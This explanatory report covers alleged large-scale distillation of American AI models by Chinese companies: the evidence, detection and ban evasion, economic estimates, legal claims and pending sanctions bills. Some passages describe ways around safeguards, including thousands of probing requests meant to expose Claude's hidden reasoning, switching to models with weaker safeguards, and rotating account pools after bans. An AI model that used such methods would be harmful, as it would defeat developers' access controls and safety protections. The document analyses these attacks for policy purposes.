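Anthropic said in February that it had attributed each campaign with "high confidence" by comparing internet addresses, technical details recorded with each request and the servers involved. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. The request details led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans. Anthropic was watching that campaign when it released a new Claude model, and says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model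 within 24 hours.

Anthropic's account is much more specific than the allegations against DeepSeek in January 2025. However, Anthropic has not published the records behind it, so outsiders can't check its conclusions. The company also has an interest in how people interpret those conclusions. In its February report, it argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported.

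The advisory provides some corroboration of Anthropic's September report. It names five of the report's seven companies, omitting SenseTime and Xiaomi, and adds StepFun. But it repeats the story of MiniMax's switch within 24 hours, as SecureWorld notes, so the agencies probably drew partly on Anthropic's evidence. OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot are more independent, since OpenAI has its own account records. The advisory's claim that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns is weaker. SecureWorld describes it as an inference for which the agencies present no direct evidence.

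### Why closing single accounts fails

A network can replace a banned account with a new one, and resellers plan for bans. CNAS found that one Chinese relay company lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses.

The cost of replacing banned accounts can be estimated from Anthropic's February figures, in which 24,000 accounts produced 16 million exchanges, or about 670 each. If a replacement account cost $5, bans would add less than one cent to the cost of each exchange. A long reasoning sample like those in DeepSeek's R1 dataset would have cost about 32 cents at OpenAI's price for o1, so a replacement account would have to cost more than $200 before bans doubled that cost.

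A developer can close a whole network of accounts at once. Anthropic says it now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts first, instead of banning them one at a time. This takes longer, and the network keeps collecting answers in the meantime, but if Anthropic acts too early, the operator learns which accounts it has found and can keep using the rest.

Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic has also strengthened verification for anyone opening an account as a student, teacher, security researcher or start-up, because fraudsters had most often exploited these kinds of account.

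### Sharing information

When a distiller splits its requests among OpenAI, Anthropic and several cloud platforms, each sees only part of the campaign. The advisory therefore recommends that model developers, cloud platforms and routing services compare what they see. This is its third recommendation, after better detection and altered responses to suspected distillers.

Anthropic already gives technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud companies and government authorities, and the White House promised in April to tell American companies about distillation attempts, according to ASIS International. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has started helping its members exchange information. CNAS noted in June that xAI, which makes Grok, was not a member, although the advisory says that Chinese companies distilled Grok too.

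CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, which are short codes calculated from a piece of text. If two companies received the same prompt, their hashes would match, so they could detect the overlap without showing each other what their customers wrote. Technology companies already use a similar system to remove terrorist material. But changing one word of a prompt normally produces a different hash, and Anthropic's example involved many variations on a prompt. The companies would need hashes that still match after small changes, which would also produce more accidental matches.

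CNAS says uncertainty about competition and privacy law has slowed the sharing of customer data between competitors, and recommends that they share only signals such as account details, network origins and hashed prompts. SecureWorld says the advisory doesn't specify who would organise the exchange or how the law would protect companies that took part.

### False alarms

Honest customers' usage can look like distillation. A company that summarises invoices sends the same instructions thousands of times with different data, and a researcher testing a model sends long lists of difficult questions on one subject. SecureWorld warns that automated rules can flag honest customers and miss distillers.

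Combining several signs helps avoid flagging honest accounts, but less than it would if the signs were unrelated. Suppose 5% of honest business accounts send very repetitive prompts and 2% use their full allowance from the first day. If these habits were unrelated, only 0.1% of honest accounts would have both. But a business launching a new product built on Claude may have both for the same reason, so the true share would be higher.

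Anthropic says it blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident they are involved in a distillation campaign or another unauthorised use. Its February and September reports on distillation give no error rate. Toner told the Senate that leading American AI companies have had "mixed success" in detecting and preventing misuse in general, though their methods are improving.

Anthropic has good reason to block a stolen API key that a distiller is using, but the block is particularly unfair to the company that owns the key, which has already suffered a theft and may now lose a service it depends on. Resellers' ordinary customers could also lose access when Anthropic closes a reseller network, although they were using Claude in breach of its regional restrictions.

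Investigations also intrude on users' privacy. Anthropic's September report describes individual conversations in detail. In one, a user with probable links to the Chinese military analysed surveillance footage of a single person, apparently believing the footage was going to Kimi. Anthropic found personal and company data from hundreds of other people in the relayed traffic, so its investigators examined material from users who had never chosen to deal with Anthropic.

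### Where barriers changed behaviour

The restrictions made distillers work harder. One unnamed company ran more than 12,000 test requests to find prompts that would expose Claude's hidden reasoning. Most of the requests failed, but the company then used the methods that worked in a larger campaign.

Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected customers. All the campaigns it found targeted generally available models. This is good evidence that limiting access to a small, known group helps prevent distillation, though Anthropic can report only the attempts it detects. Limiting access this way is very expensive for a commercial developer because it also excludes most honest customers.

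Zhipu is the clearest case of a barrier changing a distiller's plans. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu wanted strong answers to hacking exercises it had built from public information about software flaws. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried Claude Fable 5, whose cybersecurity safeguards made the results worse. Its employees eventually gave up on Fable and switched to another American company's leading model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6, which they used mainly to grade the other model's answers. Anthropic says they chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

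Fable's safeguards therefore worked, but Zhipu could still get what it wanted from one of Anthropic's competitors and from an older Anthropic model. The safeguards also covered only certain subjects, and the joint advisory alleges that Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The change of plan may have slowed Zhipu or reduced the quality of its work, but the result was still strong. By the end of September, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability, as Ruberry reported.

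## How much Chinese models owe to American outputs

GLM-5.3 was a strong model even though Zhipu had to give up on distilling Claude Fable 5, so it is unclear how much Chinese developers need American outputs. US agencies and Anthropic imply that losing all access to those outputs would hurt Chinese developers badly, while several people close to open-model development expect a modest or temporary loss. Only the accused companies have the training records that could settle the question, but published experiments narrow the range of plausible answers.

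### The case that distillation is central

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation "the critical core" of the accused companies' model development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also say distillation makes development much faster and cheaper, but give no estimate of the time or money saved.

The size of a campaign is weak evidence of its value. Resellers offer large discounts, so a company can afford to collect a lot of text that improves its models only slightly.

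Anthropic has better evidence. In February, while arguing for export controls, it wrote that Chinese companies' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". In September it reported that, in its own research, distillation produced "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding and reasoning, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It argues that general reasoning ability improves performance on almost every task, so a distilled model can improve at subjects the distiller never asked about. It also found that distilled models could help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either.

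This research measured how much student models improved, not just how much text was collected. But Anthropic's September report includes no scores or dataset sizes and doesn't identify the students. Anthropic's tests of its defences, described in August, used base models as students. Base models have a lot to gain because they haven't yet been trained to follow instructions or work as agents. Alibaba and DeepSeek already have strong models and their own training methods, so the same text might help them less.

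### The sceptics' case

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helped build the open Olmo models, thinks distillation is becoming less important as training methods change. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he explains that distillation matters mainly in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to predict example answers. Datasets for this stage have contained about a million prompts. They are most useful when a developer moves into a field where its model is weak, such as research physics, where US models are far ahead on the CritPt benchmark. The developer then has to generate and filter more data and put the model through extensive reinforcement learning. As reinforcement learning has grown, fine-tuning has come to account for less of a model's final performance.

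The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. Lambert reports that two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have found it very hard to improve their training data by switching to stronger teachers, and that a smaller model often works better. A company that lost access to Claude might therefore do nearly as well with an open-weight teacher.

Kevin Xu visited most of China's leading AI laboratories before writing about distillation in his newsletter, Interconnected. He sees distillation as a way to make up for a shortage of data, and says a complete block would be "a temporary setback". American developers buy training examples from companies such as Scale and Mercor, which pay software engineers, consultants and other professionals to produce them. China has no comparable industry, and one team told Xu that the Chinese vendors it had tried were unreliable. But such businesses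 are fairly easy to start, so he expects Chinese suppliers to appear if AI companies need them.

Anthropic's later accusations that Alibaba and Xiaomi distilled Claude weaken part of Xu's argument. Xu thought that laboratories inside large technology groups needed distillation much less than independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, because they could use data from the rest of the group. If the accusation against Alibaba is correct, it still found Claude's answers useful despite having data from its other businesses.

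Toner took a position between these views when she testified to senators in April 2026. She said distillation gave Chinese companies at least some benefit but was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up. Chinese researchers were innovative, she said, and companies could also acquire American methods through hacking, insiders or staff who changed jobs. She did not think the public evidence showed how significant distillation was. Anthropic had reported 16 million exchanges by then, and its later disclosures raised the total more than tenfold. Those disclosures strengthen the case that distillation helps but do not show how much.

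### How much text the campaigns could supply

Anthropic counts exchanges, but developers usually measure training data in tokens, so the table converts Anthropic's minimum counts at 2,000 and 10,000 tokens per exchange. The higher figure is the bottom of the range that Interconnects uses. For comparison, DeepSeek's 800,000 samples for the distilled R1 models total about 4.3 billion tokens.

| Campaign | Tokens at 2,000 per exchange | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange | Lower estimate as a multiple of the R1 dataset |
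|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported in February | 0.3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.07 |
| Moonshot, reported in February | 6.8 billion | 34 billion | 1.6 |
| MiniMax, reported in February | 26 billion | 130 billion | 6 |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 24 billion | 121 billion | 6 |
| Moonshot, May–July | 46 billion | 230 billion | 11 |
| Alibaba, May–July | 302 billion | 1,510 billion | 70 |

DeepSeek's February total was small even under the higher assumption. Interconnects described it as "only scratching the surface" of a serious experiment and expected it to have almost no effect on DeepSeek's next model. It concluded that MiniMax and Moonshot had enough material to improve their models meaningfully. For comparison, Olmo 3 used a fine-tuning dataset of 20 billion tokens, and Interconnects considered ten times that amount reasonable. The lower estimate for Alibaba is fifteen times the size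 of the Olmo 3 dataset.

The companies obtained less new training material than these totals suggest. When Claude works as an agent, each step can be a separate exchange, and each request may repeat much of the earlier conversation. If an average task took 50 steps, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cover about three million tasks.

Companies also used Claude to process material they already had. Anthropic says Zhipu had more than three million exchanges with Claude over ten days in June, mostly to clean up outputs from earlier distillation. A company may use many tokens this way to produce a few good training examples. Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax probably had more than enough text for ordinary fine-tuning, so its quality and variety would have mattered more than additional volume.

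### Measured gains from a teacher

DeepSeek's distilled R1 models show how much a student model can gain from a few billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which analyzes whether companies with less computing power can compete, compares four of these models with their teacher, R1. All four started as Qwen2.5 models and were trained on the 800,000 samples. The comparison uses MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

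| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion weights | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of its teacher's score on MATH but less than half on GPQA, where it scored 33.8%. That is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, since each GPQA question has four answer choices. Fine-tuning can teach a small model a method for solving math problems much more easily than it can give it broad scientific knowledge.

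Epoch AI also compared the students with models that had received more pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text. Without distillation, matching the students' scores would take several times as much pre-training computation on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. A developer that cared only about mathematics could therefore conclude that distillation replaces almost everything else, but that conclusion wouldn't hold for a general-purpose model.

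To estimate how much distillation improves general ability, Epoch AI looked at models that do well on many tests. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens, but its developers had also improved other parts of the process, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. In another comparison, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini probably had several times fewer weights and did worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge.

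From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company approach frontier performance with several times less computation, but not ten times less. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so on this estimate distillation would close much of the gap but not all of it.

### Where reinforcement learning takes over

Reinforcement learning can only improve a model that sometimes succeeds. When all sixteen of R1's attempts at a question failed, they got the same score, so the model learned nothing from that question. If $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that at least one of sixteen does is

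$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts, and makes 16 attempts at each question, it will produce a correct answer to only 1.6% of the questions. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises its success rate to 5% per attempt, that share rises to 56%. A small amount of distilled data can therefore make reinforcement learning far more productive. Once the model succeeds often, its own attempts can provide the rest of the training signal.

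A developer can also start this process without a teacher model, either by sampling its own model many more times and fine-tuning on the rare correct answers, or by paying people to write solutions. Both methods cost more than distillation, but neither requires access to Claude. R1-Zero could begin without examples because DeepSeek's base model already solved some AIME problems.

In experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, reinforcement learning also made the teacher's exact text matter less. Small students trained on summaries did about as well as those trained on full traces. Newer methods reduce the role of closed models further. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and a teacher evaluates it token by token. This normally requires the teacher's probabilities, which commercial APIs don't fully reveal, so developers have to use their own models or open-weight ones as teachers.

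Lambert's argument has a weakness, though. He says that writing good prompts, especially ones with carefully designed environments for reinforcement learning (tasks with tools and a way to check the result), is often the hardest part of the work. But according to Anthropic, the accused companies used Claude for this part: Zhipu had it write tasks, solutions and tests, Xiaomi used it to reconstruct the software environments its customers had been working in, and Alibaba used it to help build environments for reinforcement learning.

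So even if a student model learns only from its own attempts during reinforcement learning, an American model may have written the tasks and the grading criteria. The experiments with fixed datasets do not measure this contribution. Lambert thinks the direct use of American models as graders had little effect, because the known samples were few and a model like Fable 5 would cost too much to use throughout training. Using an American model to write an environment costs less, because the developer can reuse the environment for thousands of attempts.

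### What went into DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek has described R1's training in more detail than its accusers have described the alleged distillation. DeepSeek says in its R1 paper that it did not deliberately add synthetic data when training V3-Base, but acknowledges that some of the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. Its denial to *Nature*'s referees therefore covered only copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, not all text from OpenAI's models.

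R1-Zero is the best evidence for DeepSeek's account. It was not shown examples of reasoning, yet it came within two percentage points of the finished R1 on AIME 2024. DeepSeek did add examples when it trained R1, but even if they had all come from OpenAI's models, they could explain little of R1's performance in mathematics. They might have mattered more for writing, general conversation and readable reasoning.

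V3-Base may still have already learned to reason from web pages containing AI-generated text. DeepSeek addressed this possibility by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba released before o1. That model also learned to solve hard mathematics problems and outscored GPT-4o on AIME. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told *Nature*'s news team that he could not completely rule out that R1 had used OpenAI's examples. But he thought other groups' replications showed that DeepSeek's method could probably have worked without them.

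The NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless allege that DeepSeek distilled American models to train R1 and V3. They list twelve source models for the period from late 2024 to mid-2025. At least eight of the twelve cannot have contributed to the R1 that DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, because they did not yet exist:

| Source model on the agencies' list | Public release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
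| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | Spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The last three came out after mid-2025, so they don't fit the agencies' dates either. Of the other four, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time. The other two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not the names of any OpenAI models. They may refer to GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025, although "GPT-4 Mini" could mean the earlier GPT-4o mini.

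The allegation makes more sense if it refers to later versions. DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025, an updated R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 at the end of the year. Claude 3.7 could have contributed to the May version of R1, and GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 to V3.2. But distillation in the summer of 2025 can't explain how DeepSeek caught up with o1 in January.

The list doesn't include o1, the model that R1 matched. GPT-4 and GPT-4o answer without the long reasoning trace that made o1 and R1 unusual. The skills that DeepSeek allegedly distilled include legal work, creative writing, question answering and agentic functions, but not mathematics or competitive programming, in which R1 stood out. The list may be incomplete, and the agencies also accuse DeepSeek more generally of targeting reasoning. On the public evidence, DeepSeek may well have used some American outputs for R1,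 but the model's central advance probably did not depend on them.

The agencies' argument about cost is stronger. They call DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. The figure covers V3's final training run, and DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and experiments, so it is not the full cost of developing the model, whether or not DeepSeek used distilled data.

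### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and described it as the first open model with 2.8 trillion weights. It topped a public ranking for frontend coding within 24 hours. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026).

Six days later, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), he said Moonshot had built a sophisticated internal platform for large-scale distillation and had also obtained banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. CyberScoop noted that he did not explain how the government knew about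 the distillation.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious that week. He called K3 "pretty good" and said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. Kratsios was talking about Anthropic's model, so the two statements did not conflict. OpenAI did not make its own accusation against Moonshot until the end of September.

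Fable 5 probably didn't contribute much to K3, because Anthropic released it in June, less than seven weeks before K3 came out. Moonshot could not have collected Fable 5's answers, pre-trained a model of K3's size on them and completed reinforcement learning in that time. Fortune (2026) reported that US officials also briefly disrupted access to Fable 5 for some foreign users in June. Lambert thinks Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3 as a teacher.

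A smaller contribution is still possible. Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day with Claude between May and July. At that rate, it could have gathered a million answers in four days and used them for late fine-tuning. The NSA, CISA and FBI also allege that Moonshot used Fable 5 data for K3, but they do not say when it took the data or how much it used.

Anthropic's account offers little support for the claim about Fable. Anthropic wrote in September that only one of the misuse cases in its report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and the only such case it described in detail was Zhipu's attempt to distill Fable. When Moonshot relayed customers' requests to Claude, the vast majority went to Opus models. The government may have other information, but the published evidence is much stronger for distillation from Opus than from Fable.

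K3 also briefly identified itself as Claude when a user asked about the weather in New York, according to The AI Daily Brief. Lambert explains that a model trained to predict Claude's text picks up its common phrases, including Claude's name. The response is consistent with training on Claude's outputs, but it isn't enough to establish which version of Claude was involved, whether Moonshot requested the text itself, or how much the text improved K3. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, described the model as "somewhat distilled" in *On Kimi K3* (2026).

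Moonshot attributes its progress to research done with tightly limited computing power. Its president, Yutong Zhang, said earlier in 2026 that the company could not simply buy more and had to concentrate on fundamental research and efficiency. Moonshot also claimed less for K3 than some press coverage did, saying on its website that the model's overall performance still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

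China's Ministry of Commerce argues in its denial, as translated by CSET, that US officials have ignored the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases. This is a good argument for Fable 5 and K3, for the reasons above, but it doesn't rule out distillation from the Opus models that were available earlier. Short intervals also don't count against distillation in general, because a company that distills each new American model quickly might release its own models soon afterwards.

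The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. At least one US company, Thinking Machines, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, as Gordon reports. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use. The Trump administration treats small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), so the ministry's comparison does not address the complaint about how Moonshot obtained Claude's outputs.

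### The gap between US and Chinese models

Chinese models follow closely behind American ones, as one might expect if distillation explained most of China's progress. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP, measures the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. The best US model led the best Chinese one by roughly 26 points in September 2023. The lead fell to about 3 points when R1 came out in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5 points.

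The best US score rose from about 142 in January 2025 to 163 in June 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. At that pace, 5 points take roughly four months to gain, which matches Brockman's estimate in July that China was about four months behind. Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind the best closed models and thought six more likely. These estimates predate later American releases such as Fable 5.2.

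Benchmarks may somewhat overstate the abilities of Chinese models. Interconnects argues that Chinese developers approach benchmarks in a way that makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are. Mowshowitz suspected that K3 did better on tests than in practical use. He pointed out that Moonshot had reported every result at maximum effort, a setting at which K3 typically used many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol did in similar tests.

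Even a perfectly measured gap would not reveal what distillation contributed. Let $L$ be the lag that people observe, $L_0$ the lag without distillation and $d$ the time that distillation saves:

$$L=L_0-d$$

If Chinese companies are observed to be four months behind, distillation might be saving them one month or eight, depending on whether they would otherwise be five months behind or a year. Changes in the gap don't isolate the effect of distillation either, because chips, research talent and new methods change at the same time. The US lead widened between January and November 2025 even though, according to the agencies, several Chinese companies were distilling American models. Without distillation it might have widened more.

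Mowshowitz judged that K3's post-training was closer to the frontier than its pre-training. Distillation could explain this gap because it mainly helps with post-training. But so could skill in reinforcement learning, which Interconnects describes as a particular strength of Chinese laboratories despite their shortage of computing power.

### What a perfect block would cost

Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving allows a rough calculation. Suppose distillation reduces the computation a company needs by a factor of $k$, and the company's effective computing power (its chips combined with better training methods) grows by a factor of $g$ each year. Losing distillation would then set the company back by

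$$t=\frac{\ln k}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

If effective computing power quadruples every year and distillation provides a threefold saving, losing it would cause a delay of about nine and a half months. If the saving is only 1.5-fold, the delay would be three and a half months. The growth rate is an assumption and the saving would vary by skill, but even a substantial saving in computation can amount to less than a year of progress.

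The lower estimate is more realistic if companies can replace what they lose. They would keep the outputs they have already collected, and a block could not cover open-weight models. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. Chinese companies could also train on outputs from each other's open models, or pay experts to write examples, as American developers do. The delay would shrink as these substitutes improved.

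A block could also set Chinese developers back more than calculated, because they use American models for more than training data. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and research model architectures, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code for its internal software development. Under a block, these companies would have to rely on weaker programming assistants, which would slow their research even if they had never trained on Claude's outputs.

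Companies with few chips would find it hardest to adjust to a block on distillation. Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, since a company can buy answers it would otherwise need its own chips to generate. It also says that access to a banned API is far easier to get than tens of thousands of smuggled chips. Export controls therefore make distillation more valuable to Chinese developers, and blocking it would make a chip shortage more damaging.

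The loss would also vary by subject. In mathematics, many models can now serve as teachers, and a program can check the answers. In a new field where only the best American models perform well, Chinese developers would have no comparable open model to learn from and might rarely get a correct answer from their own models. They would probably fall furthest behind there, at least until an open-weight model caught up.

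## Law and government action behind the companies' rules

OpenAI and Anthropic can close accounts used for distillation, but they have little power to punish the company behind those accounts. A Just Security article argues that companies therefore stand to gain a lot from distillation and lose almost nothing, and that only the US government can change this.

Suppose distillation is worth $B$ to a company, and there is a probability $p$ that someone identifies the company and imposes a penalty $F$. The threat deters the company only if

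$$pF>B$$

If a company would gain $10 million by breaking the rules and has a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $20 million to deter it. Anthropic says it identified the companies it accused with high confidence, so their chance of being caught was already high, but the penalty was little more than the price of new accounts.

*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, fears Chinese companies are choosing to stay six to twelve months behind in exchange for spending 5 to 10% as much. Epoch AI estimates a smaller saving, but even one much smaller than Harrigan describes would outweigh the cost of a ban.

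### Claims a developer could bring

The simplest claim is breach of contract. The developer has to show that the defendant agreed to its terms, broke them and caused a loss. But a reseller or someone using a false identity often accepted the terms, and a company that bought transcripts from a data vendor may never have accepted them. The loss is also hard to measure, since the defendant may have paid for the answers. A developer that won in a US court would still have to collect from a company whose assets are mostly in China.

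A trade secret claim requires information that is valuable because it is secret, that the owner took reasonable steps to protect, and that someone acquired by improper means. Fraudulent accounts help to show improper means. Secrecy is harder to show, because the developer sells its model's answers to anyone who meets its conditions. Hidden reasoning traces have a stronger claim to secrecy. Toner suggests that distillation might also count as improperly acquiring a trade secret if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data. Just Security calls the status of extracted outputs a novel question.

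The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids access to a computer without authorisation. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, says a campaign that uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to defeat access controls probably violates it. The law applies even more clearly to the use of stolen API keys. It is harder to apply to a genuine customer, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not break it merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain.

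Prosecutors could bring hacking or trade secret charges, but they would struggle to get defendants in China into a US court. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing AI secrets from Google, but he had worked for Google and lived in California. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted that Anthropic did not announce lawsuits against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax when it accused them that February.

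### Sanctions in stages

Just Security proposes that the government use its national security powers instead, in three stages. The government would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List and normally refuse licences to supply them. To list a company, the Commerce Department needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens US national security or foreign policy interests, which is a much lower standard than in a criminal court.

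A listed company could still rent chips in foreign data centres, so in the second stage the president would declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that allows restrictions on foreign transactions. The order would stop US cloud companies from supplying the listed companies with computing power for AI training. It would also freeze the US property of individual researchers, executives and reseller operators involved in the campaigns.

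If distillation continued, the government would freeze the companies' own property and threaten foreign cloud providers that kept serving them. Each stage would include conditions for lifting the penalties, such as a verifiable promise to dismantle the account networks. The aim is to give companies a reason to stop before they face the harshest penalties.

Zhipu's history suggests that the first stage would be weak by itself. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces, and Anthropic alleges that Zhipu was distilling Claude on a large scale in June 2026. The listing punished Zhipu's help to the military, so it gave the company no particular reason to avoid distillation.

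### Bills in Congress

Two bills would create penalties specifically for distillation. Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). It would direct the government to identify offenders in China and Russia, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) says the State Department would make the assessment and publish a list of "attackers", who would become eligible for the Entity List and for blocking sanctions.

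Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, lead the Senate version, the BLADE Act. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) would require penalties, although the Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Hagerty Lead Colleagues in Introducing Bill* (2026) describes the bill as authorising them. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to identify offenders, including foreign resellers. Within 210 days it "shall add" them to the Entity List, along with subsidiaries in which they own at least 50%. The president "shall" also block their property, but could waive either penalty by certifying to Congress that a waiver serves the national interest.

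The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also get around access controls, use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically prohibit such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and timing of requests, coordination between accounts or a focus on particular skills.

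Because one condition is enough, a company could qualify without any fraud. The bill covers any foreign person who carries out such an attack, whether Chinese or not, but it doesn't cover American companies. A Canadian start-up that paid for Claude under its own name and trained a competing model on the answers could end up on the same list as DeepSeek.

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, similarly objects that federal sanctions under the House bill should not depend on terms of service, which are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. She would limit sanctions to cases involving both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and would protect academic research and security testing. She also wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each listed company, because it would probably rely on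 what AI developers told it. The BLADE Act forbids the Commerce Department from publishing a developer's confidential information without permission, so an accused company might not see the account records behind its listing.

Other proposals are less punitive. The AI Cyber Defense Act, from Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by foreign entities. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals to limit the government's own use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department that also covers models distilled from those of ten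 named Chinese companies.

### What the government had done by December 2026

No law penalising distillation appears to have passed by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 in April (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill in mid-November (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

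The executive branch has also moved cautiously. In 2025 a committee of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List as security risks. The administration held off to avoid tension with Beijing, according to Reuters reporting cited in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). On 21 July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories whose models depended on "theft", and said officials were finding watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. But Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not listed any company for distillation.

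The measures that did take effect in November concerned chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips. A separate rule, in force since 19 November, aims to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power in overseas data centres by requiring licences.

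The computing rule could hurt the accused companies more than any ban. If Moonshot loses overseas computing completely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more, according to people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But the rule is aimed at Chinese companies in general, and Moonshot can't escape it by giving up distillation, so the rule does little to discourage the practice. It may also make American models' outputs more valuable.

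| Measure | Main effect | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 | Public list; optional export restrictions and sanctions | Approved in committee in April; not passed by mid-November |
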